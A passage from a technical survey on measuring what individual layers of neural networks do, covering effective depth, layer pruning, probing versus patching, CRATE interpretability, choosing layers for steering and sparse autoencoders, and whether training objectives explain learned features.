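| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 23 (0.86) | 24 (0.89) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 27 (0.58) | 40 (0.85) | 45 (0.96) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 43 (0.69) | 60 (0.95) | 61 (0.97) |

Yi Hu and colleagues emphasise that the share is fairly stable across model sizes. It also changed little with harder tasks or with training on long chains of reasoning. The choice of definition affects it more than any of these factors. Depending on the definition, the 32B model has either 21 layers left for refinement or only 3. The definitions can also be unstable across tasks. For one 1.5B model, the half-distance rule gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on competition maths and layer 1 on GSM8K.

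Curth and colleagues partly dispute the finding that how much of its depth a model uses does not depend on the difficulty of the task. They argue that earlier tests defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. In their own test, the model reads a short family story and answers with a single word. For example, if Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". Answering requires combining between two and ten relationships.

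In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit lens found plausible answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Patching showed that models generally began passing information between tokens earlier when the chain was longer. Pretrained models therefore seem to adapt their use of depth a little to the length of the chain, at least on this task. The evidence for this adaptation was clearest in GPT-2 and Pythia models after full fine-tuning on the task, but those models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than any in their training.

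A different quantity with the same name led to a more basic objection. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure how many distinct states the stream passes through:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(1-k/L)\,\rho(k)},$$

where $\rho(k)$ is the average similarity, by CKA, of layers that are $k$ steps apart. The result is 1 if all layers are alike and $L$ if they have nothing in common. Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, scores about 1.5, which seems to imply that nearly all its layers are wasted.

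But each state contains all the earlier ones, so even if every layer adds something entirely new and equally large, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is only $2L/(L+1)$, or 1.94 for 32 layers. Models with random weights score in the same low range as trained ones. Gahtan and colleagues found that 15 of 16 language models fell 20–44% below the $2L/(L+1)$ reference, mostly because their layers add similar vectors. Similar additions can still be useful, so they reject the interpretation that a low value means some layers are unused.

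*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests why similar layers could be useful. It describes a regime in which each layer takes a small step along a smooth path, much as a computer approximates a curve with short straight segments. Adding layers then reduces the error without adding a new kind of computation.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the skipping test on models of protein sequences and found that, as in text models, skipping later layers often changed the rest of the computation very little. Models that do not generate sequences from left to right also had a second region of weak effects among the early layers.

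### Evidence from pruning

Pruning removes layers permanently, usually to reduce the compute needed to run a model. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) summarises several well-known results. The ShortGPT study by Men and others found that language models can lose many of their middle layers with limited damage, and Gromov and others found that some models tolerate losing up to half of their deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues note that Gromov and others' result held for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but not for maths.

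How many layers a model can lose depends heavily on how its performance is measured. Gahtan and colleagues skipped 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers without retraining, starting with those whose output was most similar to their input, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. None of their eight models could lose more than two layers before perplexity rose by over 10%, and two models could not lose even one. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose from 4.6 to 5.8 with two layers removed and to 56.1 with eight removed. Perplexity changes whenever the probability of the correct token changes, but a multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the right option still scores highest.

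The order of removal also matters. *Rethinking Layer Relevance* compares that similarity ranking with the accuracy lost when each layer is removed. The magnitude of the correlation was moderate in Pythia (0.46), weak in Mistral (0.23) and very weak in OLMo (0.15). Removing OLMo's layer 16, which ranks as unimportant by similarity, cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

Pruning by measured accuracy worked much better than pruning by similarity. The researchers removed 25% of Llama 3 8B separately for each of eight tasks, recomputing the ranking after every removal. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.5%, compared with a fall to 59.5% using similarity. The approach took 4.6 hours on average instead of about nine minutes. Its results also depend on the task, since removing one block of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on maths instructions and 1% on programming instructions.

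Many pruning studies fine-tune the model briefly after removing layers, which makes their results harder to interpret. In the same paper, removing a random 25% of the layers worked almost as well after fine-tuning as removing carefully chosen ones. The choice mattered again at 50%. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), the model scored 42 with the accuracy-based ranking, 31 with similarity and 21 with random removal. Success after fine-tuning shows that the remaining layers can be trained to work without the missing ones, but it doesn't measure how much the missing layers contributed before they were removed.

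### Why removal effects and state measures disagree

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applies both linear probes and patching to a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The transformer has one token for each patch of the image and a class token, from which it computes the answer. Huang and Chang trained the probes to read the count from single tokens, and patched those tokens between images with different counts.

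| Layers | Object token: probe | Object token: patching | Class token: probe | Class token: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | Adding or hiding an object changes the count | Low accuracy | No change |
| Middle | Rising, but imprecise | Changes the count | Above 90% | No change |
| Final | Above 90% | No change | High accuracy | Changes the count |

In one middle-layer test, researchers replaced a square's token in an image with one object with the same square's token from an image with two. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, although the square was identical. The token evidently contained some information about the rest of the image, and the network used it even though a probe could not reliably read the count there. In the final layers, object tokens contained the count in a form the probe could read, but too late to affect the class token.

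Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the class token in the middle layers, so later additions override a patch made there. The study covers one small network and 20 pairs of images. Because it patches whole token states, it shows where the network uses information, which may not be the layer that computed it.

Such mismatches are likely because information can stay in the residual stream long after the network last uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a probe distinguished the tasks with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, while the causal effect centred on layer 5. The probe could apparently rely on words that differed between the tasks.

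Information can also be easy to read from a network but irrelevant to its task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers that match opening and closing brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested and how far away its matching bracket was, but deleting either signal from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers cut the attention link in layer 1 to the bracket that had to be closed next.

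The size of the change at a layer can be a misleading guide to that layer's effect on the answer. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, gave language models maths problems with typing errors and similar noise. They measured how far each layer's features moved, and how often restoring the clean features at that layer (patching) corrected the answer. In the two models where patching was reliable enough, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3, the rank correlation between the two measures was between −0.72 and −0.88, so patching usually worked least often at the layers that moved most. However, neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers.

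## What layer measurements add to interpretability

Layer gains show where a network changes its features, and removal effects show which of those changes the output depends on. Interpretability research aims to explain in words what the network is doing. A network can be easy to explain in one respect and hard in another, which matters most for networks derived from rate reduction.

### Knowing the operation and knowing the features

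Operational interpretability means knowing which mathematical operation a layer performs and what it is for. Semantic interpretability means knowing what the layer's features stand for, for example that one direction in feature space represents animals' legs. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction for CRATE, but call the first kind "mathematical".

CRATE's attention step projects tokens onto learned subspaces and mixes tokens that look alike there. We can know this formula without knowing what the subspaces represent, because training on X-rays instead of animal photographs would produce different subspaces with the same formula. CRATE's objective, sparse rate reduction, doesn't determine what each neuron represents either, since swapping two neurons throughout the network leaves its value unchanged. The attention step's effect also needs testing, because the step as written can raise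 the coding rate it is supposed to lower.

Researchers have to look at examples to find out what the subspaces represent. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) ran a picture of a horse through a trained CRATE and picked out by eye four attention heads that seemed meaningful. The same heads responded to legs, bodies, faces and ears in pictures of other animals. Because the team selected heads that looked meaningful, the result does not show what share of CRATE's heads have a clear meaning.

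### Object outlines in attention maps

The derivation could still make features easier to interpret. Yu and colleagues tested this with segmentation, the task of marking which parts of an image belong to an object. They used attention maps, which show how strongly the class token attends to each image patch. These maps often outline the main object in vision transformers trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, but usually don't in ordinary vision transformers trained to classify images.

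The team trained CRATE and ordinary vision transformers on class labels, turned their attention maps into masks, and compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The score is the area shared by the mask and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. A mask that is the same size as the object and covers half of it scores 33%.

| Network and training | Small model | Base model |
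|---|---|---|
| CRATE, class labels | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| Vision transformer, class labels | 14.1% | 19.2% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 27.0% | 27.3% |

CRATE came closer to DINO than the ordinary classifiers did, but its lead over them shrank from 9.8 points in the smaller model to 4.4 in the larger one.

Swapping individual parts of the small model showed that CRATE's attention helped more than its sparse coding step. Giving the ordinary transformer CRATE's attention raised its score from 14.1% to 22.0%, while giving it only the sparse coding step raised the score to 18.4%. CRATE's attention mainly links tokens that resemble each other, which may be enough to group the patches of one object, whether or not the attention step lowers the coding rate.

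A harder test, MaskCut, finds and outlines objects using the token features, without further training. On a scale from 0 to 100, CRATE-Base scored 1.0, the ordinary classifier 0.4 and the DINO model 1.8. CRATE's score rose with depth, as expected if each layer groups related tokens more tightly. Yang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one, later measured 1.1 for CRATE-α Base and 1.4 for CRATE-α Large. CRATE's advantage over the ordinary classifier therefore extends to larger models, but the outlines are still poor.

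### Neurons in CRATE language models

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, compared CRATE with GPT-2 on text. They trained both designs with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers on 100 to 160 billion tokens. The largest CRATE had 81 million weights and the largest GPT-2 had 124 million. They widened CRATE's dictionary so that each layer had as many neurons as the matching GPT-2 layer, and scored the neurons in three steps:

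1. One language model, Mistral 7B, reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and describes what they have in common.
2. Another, Llama 2 7B, uses only this description to predict how active the neuron is at each token of some excerpts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100 and averaged over neurons and layers.

The three versions of the test use different excerpts in step 2: a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts, only random excerpts, or eight-token excerpts covering the neuron's whole range of activity. Each cell in the table shows CRATE's score, then GPT-2's.

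| Layers | Mixed excerpts | Random excerpts | Short excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 at every size except one layer, where GPT-2 scored clearly higher. The paper's headline improvement of 103% is the six-layer result on random excerpts. At 12 layers, CRATE still scored much higher on random excerpts, but only 7% higher on mixed excerpts and 3% higher on short ones. All the scores are low. A score of 6.4 is a correlation of 0.064, so the descriptions predicted very little of what a typical neuron did in either design.

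The lead also depends on the model that predicts the activity. Bai and Ma repeated the mixed-excerpt test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and concluded that the choice of model did not matter. However, averaging their layer scores shows that CRATE's lead shrank from 3.4 points to 0.15 with two layers, and from 4.6 to 1.6 with three. With six layers it changed little, from 1.9 to 1.7.

CRATE predicted text less well than GPT-2. With three layers, its loss was 3.46, compared with 3.11 for GPT-2, so it typically gave the correct next token about 30% less probability. Worse models might have simpler neurons, so Bai and Ma also scored the 12-layer CRATE about halfway through training. Its loss was higher then, but its neurons were less readable. This makes that explanation less likely, although comparing CRATE with a GPT-2 of equal loss would have been a better test.

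A layer measurement from the same study complicates the link between CRATE's design and its readable neurons. Early in training, the share of active neurons fell steadily from layer to layer, as the design intends. This pattern faded later, even though the neurons were more readable at the end than halfway through. How steadily the share falls across layers may therefore be a poor guide to how readable the neurons are.

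The usual way to get readable features from an ordinary model is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's features as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. The hope is that each vector represents one thing. In models with one to three layers, sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 scored higher than CRATE's own neurons on short excerpts and lower on longer ones. Training them on CRATE raised its short-excerpt score from 11.1 to 16.9 on average, so a separate autoencoder still helped even though CRATE has sparse coding built in.

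No independent team seems to have repeated the neuron scoring on a larger CRATE. Yang and colleagues trained a CRATE-α language model with 120 million weights, but compared it with other models by loss. Its loss on web text was 3.14 after 55% of the training steps used for the original CRATE, which reached 3.37. GPT-2 reached 2.85.

Later work suggests that sparsity can make neurons readable even in a network that isn't derived from rate reduction. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and all but the eight most active are set to zero. A language model used descriptions of the neurons to judge whether they would be active in new excerpts. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss, 67% for one with the same width, and 50% for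 guessing.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies models in which most weights are zero. Roughly a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss had an interpretation that held up on new text. The share was far lower in dense models of similar size.

### Hopes for mathematical reasoning about safety

Around the start of 2024, CRATE drew attention on LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI safety. The post *Striking Implications for Learning Theory, Interpretability — and Safety?* argued that, if the derivation was right, people could reason mathematically about what a trained model was optimising. This might lead to proofs of some premises of safety arguments. The post also said the CRATE team expected features to be sparse and aligned with individual neurons, which, if true, could make a model easier to read and change.

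The post's author, who admitted to lacking the expertise to assess the paper fully, raised the difficulty that language models appear to have many more features than dimensions, so the features cannot all be perpendicular. The author suggested that they might be nearly perpendicular, since a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions.

One commenter was encouraged by the shared code and competitive accuracy but found few measurements or concrete examples of interpretability beyond attention maps. Someone replied with other results, mostly for images, such as units that responded to animals' heads or legs. Commenters also worried about scale, since the largest CRATE language models were about the size of BERT and GPT-2. One suggested that a good test would need a model with at least 7 billion parameters.

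Bai and Ma have since supplied some of the missing measurements, with mixed results. The objection about scale still stands, since their largest CRATE has about 1% as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model. The hope for mathematical reasoning now looks weaker, because Hu and colleagues found that training can make the layer objective worse.

Even a proof that every layer compresses its tokens would only be about coding rates. To prove that a model will refuse dangerous requests, for example, someone would also need to know which features represent danger and how the output depends on them, and the derivation does not provide that information.

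### Choosing a layer to read

In ordinary transformers, layer scores mostly help researchers decide where to apply their tools. Choosing a layer for a probe is fairly simple. Researchers can train a probe at every layer, pick the layer that does best on held-out data, and report its accuracy on fresh data. Trying every layer is worthwhile because a middle layer often does better than the last.

The scores can also locate the layer where a property becomes readable, but that layer depends on the method of reading. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared the logit lens with a method that puts a small trained network in front of the same output step, using the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and tasks such as continuing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". The trained network got 91% of the sequences right at layer 5, while the logit lens got none right before layer 18. The information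 may already be present at layer 5 in a form that the output step cannot use, but the trained network could also have done part of the task itself by learning that Thursday follows Wednesday.

### Choosing a layer to steer

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The vector is often the difference between the average features on two groups of texts, such as cheerful and neutral ones. Researchers often use how well a layer's features separate the two groups as a guide to where to add the vector. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers only at layers where the vector classifies examples with an F1 score above 0.7. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

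In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layer where probes work best is also the best layer for steering, using three models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose layers run from 0 to 27, probes trained on emotion in sound or images worked best on text at the last layer. Adding a joy vector there raised the joy score of the model's replies by only 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding it at layer 18 raised the score by 0.15, and adding it at four layers together raised it by 0.55. The 26-fold advantage reported in the paper is for steering at four layers over steering at the last layer alone. Layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of the last layer, and the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero.

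*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no consistent relationship in speech models between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there. The correlation was close to zero for speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, but 0.64 for age in HuBERT.

| Model | Property | Most readable layer | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Emotion | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Emotion | 25 | 15 |
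| MiniCPM-o | Emotion | 10 | 19 |
| Whisper | Sex or gender | 9 | 23 |
| HuBERT | Age | 13 | 12 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best where a property is already readable and enough layers remain to act on the change. Their rule scores a layer by subtracting a threshold from its probe accuracy, subtracting a minimum from the number of layers after it, and multiplying the two results. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and a minimum of zero, three layers with probe accuracies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and with 10, 6 and 1 layers after them, score 1.0, 1.8 and 0.4. Under this rule, the layer with an accuracy of 0.8 is the best place to steer.

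With its threshold and minimum fitted to each model, the rule picked the best layer in Qwen, but was off by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. Adding the joy vector at four layers of MiniCPM had no clear effect, so the "best" layer for that model may mean little.

Wang and colleagues recommend steering between about half and three quarters of the way through a model. That range did not work for the factual answers Billa studied in Gemma, where steering had no effect at the middle layer and worked only in late layers, such as layer 22.

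Billa found that logit lens accuracy was a better guide. Across 24 concept families, a family's highest accuracy at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Accuracy also helped predict which layers would work, partly because both accuracy and the steering effect rise with depth. After controlling for depth, the correlation was 0.51. Both measurements concern the next token, so logit lens accuracy may be a less useful guide for steering the tone of a whole reply, as Wang and colleagues did.

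Later layers can also undo the change made by steering. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered at a layer where probes worked well, but the model's behaviour did not change. Probes on later layers showed that the effect disappeared after a few layers. Steering over a range of layers made it last until the output.

Steering is sometimes unreliable wherever researchers apply it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested vectors from probes and two other methods at several token positions and in several parts of a model. Steering corrected some answers and made others worse, with no consistent improvement. Applying it more often mainly worsened results on more problems.

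Probe accuracy can help narrow the search for a layer to intervene on, but it can't replace testing the intervention. A sensible test covers several layers and compares each result with the effect of a random vector of the same length.

### Choosing a layer for a sparse autoencoder

Training sparse autoencoders for large models takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use whichever ones are available. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used one trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, but steering gave better results at layer 33. The researchers acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing the results could introduce bias.

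In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single autoencoder on all the layers of a model. For any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer, but that layer could differ from token to token. A feature may therefore have no single best layer, and an autoencoder trained on one layer could miss the feature on many tokens.

Researchers must also decide whether to describe a layer's output or the computation that produces it. Korznikov and colleagues used their sparse transformer to compare the two approaches because each of its neurons adds a known vector to the residual stream. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one MLP, and a transcoder to predict the same output from the MLP's input. On average, the closest match to each neuron's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.47 in the autoencoder and 0.71 in the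 transcoder. In this small model, learning from both input and output recovered the layer's vectors more accurately than learning from the output alone.

### Comparing models and finding layers that do little

Researchers can also use layer scores to track a model during training, as Bai and Ma did by comparing two checkpoints, or to compare models of different sizes. Billa measured five Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Average peak logit lens accuracy rose from 0.055 to 0.118, and the number of concepts that steering could change rose from 5 to 9 out of 23. Both levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters.

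To find layers that do little, researchers often compare the residual stream before and after each layer. Lawson and colleagues found that neighbouring layers of Pythia models become more similar as the models get larger, even after subtracting the average vector at each layer. High similarity only identifies candidates for removal. Researchers still need to skip a layer to test whether it matters, as with OLMo's layer 16.

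## Whether an objective explains the features a network learns

Layer measurements describe what a network does to its features, but not why training produced those features instead of others. A popular kind of explanation names an objective. For example, a network might place its classes in perpendicular subspaces because training maximised rate reduction, and that arrangement has the highest rate reduction. The argument relies on four premises:

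1. Training brings the network close to an optimum of the objective.
2. All the optima share the pattern we want to explain.
3. Rival objectives predict a different pattern.
4. If the claim is about layers, the objective also determines the representations before the last one.

### How close training comes to an optimum

Checking the first premise requires knowing the best possible value of the objective. For a language model trained on real text, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because it depends on the unknown entropy of the text. Rate reduction is easier to check because Peng Wang and colleagues derived a formula for its maximum in the version that penalises large features. They then trained fully connected networks to maximise the same quantity on small sets of images. The last column of the table gives the cosine of the smallest angle between any two class subspaces. This cosine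 is zero if all the subspaces are perpendicular to each other.

| Images | Classes | Value reached | Maximum | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from MNIST | 4 | 37.38 | 37.38 | 0.000006 |
| 2,500 from MNIST | 10 | 37.41 | 37.41 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | 4 | 215.61 | 215.61 | 0.004 |

The networks reached the maximum to two decimal places. This is good evidence for the first premise, but only for training images with correct labels and classes of equal size.

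Training without labels was less successful. Yu and colleagues took batches of 20 images, made 50 altered copies of each, and treated the copies of one image as a class. The coding rate of all the features grew quickly, and the objective then stalled at what they believe was a local maximum. Sorting the CIFAR-10 features into ten groups matched the true classes for 57.0% of images. When they rescaled the objective so that the features first contracted and then spread out, the figure rose to 68.4%. Features trained with labels reached over 99% on the training images. Without labels, the learned features depended heavily on the course of training, and the properties of the global maximum explain little about them.

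### What the optima have in common

At every local maximum of the penalised objective, the classes are perpendicular to each other and each class has the same variance in every direction it uses. But the number of directions a class uses can differ between local maxima. A class of $m_k$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can use any number from zero to the smaller of $m_k$ and $d$, provided the total over all classes does not exceed the smaller of $m$ and $d$.

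At a global maximum, the classes use every available dimension, with dimensions allocated to the smallest classes first. Peng Wang and colleagues tested the theory on four classes of unequal size with 100 features, applying gradient ascent directly to the feature vectors. The last column below follows from their theorem.

| Vectors in the class | Dimensions found | Dimensions at the global maximum |
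|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 30 |
| 40 | 27 | 40 |
| 60 | 26 | 30 |
| 70 | 23 | 0 |

Their formulas give the objective a value of about 50.9 for the arrangement that gradient ascent found and 55.9 for the global maximum, so gradient ascent stopped about 9% short. This was fortunate, because the global maximum sends every vector in the largest class to zero. Wang and colleagues note that a local maximum may be preferable when class sizes differ. The objective explains why the classes are perpendicular, but not why each class ended up with about 25 dimensions.

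The ambiguity remains when the classes are equal in size, because every division that uses all the dimensions then has the same value. With four classes and the MNIST network's 32 features, giving each class 8 dimensions is as good as giving one class 29 and the others 1 each. We therefore can't tell from the agreement in the first table how many dimensions each class used.

Maximizing rate reduction does not determine the individual features, because rotating them all together leaves rate reduction unchanged. A rotation of 128 features has 8,128 independent angles, and the objective does not constrain any of them.

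### Changing the objective and keeping the network

Yu and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether different objectives lead to different features. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and, separately, with an approach they call maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²). With MCR² and 128 output features, each class spanned more than ten dimensions, close to the average of 12.8 that ten perpendicular classes could have. With cross-entropy, the features of each class varied in far fewer directions. The network and the images were the same, so the difference must come from the loss.

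The number of dimensions is better evidence for MCR² than the angles are. An earlier loss called OLE, for orthogonal low-rank embedding, also makes classes perpendicular. It maximises

$$\|Z\|_*-\sum_j\|Z^{(j)}\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The result is never positive, and it is zero whenever the classes are perpendicular, however many dimensions they have. According to Yu and colleagues, OLE typically leads to one dimension per class. Perpendicular classes would therefore fit either objective, but classes with ten dimensions favour MCR².

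The choice of loss also affected how well the network coped with wrong labels. Yu and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels at random and measured accuracy:

| Share of labels corrupted | Cross-entropy | MCR² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.91% | 91.16% |
| 20% | 86.12% | 89.70% |
| 30% | 79.15% | 88.18% |
| 40% | 72.45% | 86.66% |
| 50% | 60.37% | 84.30% |

They infer from the coding rates that the MCR² network compressed only the images with valid labels, but they list the reason for this robustness as an open question. The two networks used identical training settings, which may suit one loss better than the other. Stopping the cross-entropy network early, before it had memorised the wrong labels, might have narrowed the gap. The table shows that the choice of loss affected accuracy, but not that the extra dimensions caused the improvement.

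### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge to a single vector, may be the best example of a feature pattern derived from a loss. Papyan and others observed it late in training with cross-entropy, and found that the vectors of different classes also become as easy to separate as possible.

The theory treats every final feature vector $z_i$ as a free variable, as if the network could place each training image wherever it liked. Let $W$ be the matrix of the last classifier, and let $y_i$ be the label of image $i$. The loss, with small penalties on the size of the features and weights, is

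$$\sum_i\Big[-\log\mathrm{softmax}(Wz_i)_{y_i}+\frac{\mu}{2}\|z_i\|^2\Big]+\frac{\nu}{2}\|W\|_F^2.$$

The collapse follows in three steps:

1. Hold $W$ fixed. Each $z_i$ now appears in only one term of the sum, and that term depends on the image only through its label.
2. Cross-entropy is convex in $z_i$ and the penalty is strictly convex, so the term has exactly one minimum. Two images with the same label have the same minimum.
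3. At an optimum, each $z_i$ must be at this minimum for the optimal $W$. All images in a class therefore share one vector.

A longer argument shows that, with $K$ classes of equal size and enough dimensions, the class vectors have equal length and the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, unless the penalties are so strong that all the features shrink to zero. For ten classes, the angle is about 96.4°. Every optimum has this shape, apart from rotation, so the second premise holds much better here than for the dimensions of MCR².

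The usual justification for free features is that large networks have enough weights to produce almost any features for their training images. Wang and colleagues made the same assumption for rate reduction, and their trained networks did reach the predicted maximum. But under this assumption, the derivation doesn't depend on the images or the network. If someone shuffled all the labels and the network managed to fit them, the derivation would predict the same collapse in the final features, even though the images labeled "cat" would be a random mix. The theory also predicts that cat features are as far from dog features as from truck features, and it makes no prediction about new images or earlier layers.

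### Networks with equal loss and different features

A direct way to challenge the second premise is to find two networks that do equally well on an objective but have different features. Such networks are easy to find when the objective is mutual information. Several methods from around 2018 trained image networks without labels by maximising an estimate of the mutual information between the features of two parts or versions of an image. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) tested whether mutual information explains why these methods work.

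In one experiment, researchers cut MNIST digits into top and bottom halves and trained an encoder (a network that outputs features) on each half. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the top half's features. With raw pixels instead of these features, the classifier's accuracy was about 85%.

In their first experiment, the encoders were always invertible. An invertible function loses no information, so every choice of weights gave the same, maximal mutual information between the two sets of features. Classification accuracy still improved during training, because the gradient came from an estimate of the mutual information that favoured some weights over others. The team then trained an invertible encoder to make the linear classifier's task as hard as possible. Its features were worse for classification than raw pixels, although their mutual information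 was still at the maximum.

One of the two estimates they used, InfoNCE, measures how well a function $f$, the critic, can match each top half $x_i$ to its own bottom half $y_i$ among the $K$ in a batch:

$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_j e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}\right].$$

It can never exceed $\log K$, or 4.85 nats for their batches of 128. With a small neural network as the critic, the features were barely better than pixels, whereas the simple critic $x^\top Wy$ gave clearly better ones. If mutual information were the reason for success, the neural network should have done better, because a more flexible critic allows a more accurate estimate. For the second estimate, the simple critic also gave the lower value, so its estimate of mutual information was worse even though its features were better.

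Tschannen and colleagues also trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one to reach the same estimated value. The convolutional encoder's features were clearly better for classification, although the two encoders had similar numbers of weights and both reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

Tschannen and colleagues still look to an objective as the explanation, but suggest replacing mutual information with a different one, since InfoNCE with a simple critic is equivalent to a known loss that pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, one of the teams whose method they question, had also credited more than mutual information. Their 2018 paper, *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, reported that building knowledge about nearby parts of the image into the objective could greatly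 improve the features.

Language models provide a similar example with an ordinary training loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained transformers to fill in missing words in sentences from an artificial grammar. Because they wrote the grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They used linear probes to read parts of each sentence's grammatical structure from the features.

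| Model | Loss | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to have poor features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same design and 235 million weights. The second was also trained to make its features less useful for such tasks without raising the loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical transformer whose features are the correct probabilities of the missing words. It has the lowest possible loss, but its features give the lowest accuracy of the three, so the differences in loss cannot explain the differences in accuracy.

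The second model shows that a network can have poor features at almost the same loss, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them. Liu and colleagues also found differences between models that had not been sabotaged. Larger models had better features than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 2.0% to 6.9% on three kinds of artificial text. Features also kept improving after the loss had stopped falling. It is hard to bring a model so close to the lowest possible loss on real text, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

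### The two skulls

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that agree on nearly every possible input. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputting the pixel's colour. The activity of any neuron over all pixels is also a picture, so one can look at every feature directly.

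The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from sets of 15. One line of breeding produced a network that draws a skull. The team converted that network into standard layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

The hidden features are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and the neurons contain only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network doesn't seem to represent the symmetry in any of its 12 hidden layers, and the skull becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network opens the mouth or closes an eye, while such changes in the trained network distort the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's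 features fractured, because it computes one idea (such as the shape of both halves of the face) in several unconnected places, and entangled, because things that should be separate affect one another.

The trained network might contain orderly features in a rotated form, spread over many neurons. To test this, the team also plotted the features along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and changed the weights in random directions, which favours no particular set of neurons. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still produced sensible variations of the skull.

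The reason the networks differ is less clear. People chose the evolved pictures, the networks grew over time, and nobody set the skull as a target. Symmetry also appeared long before the skull did. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolution with finished pictures as targets and produced more bloated networks. This suggests that a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. The evidence is also narrow, with detailed comparisons of only three pictures.

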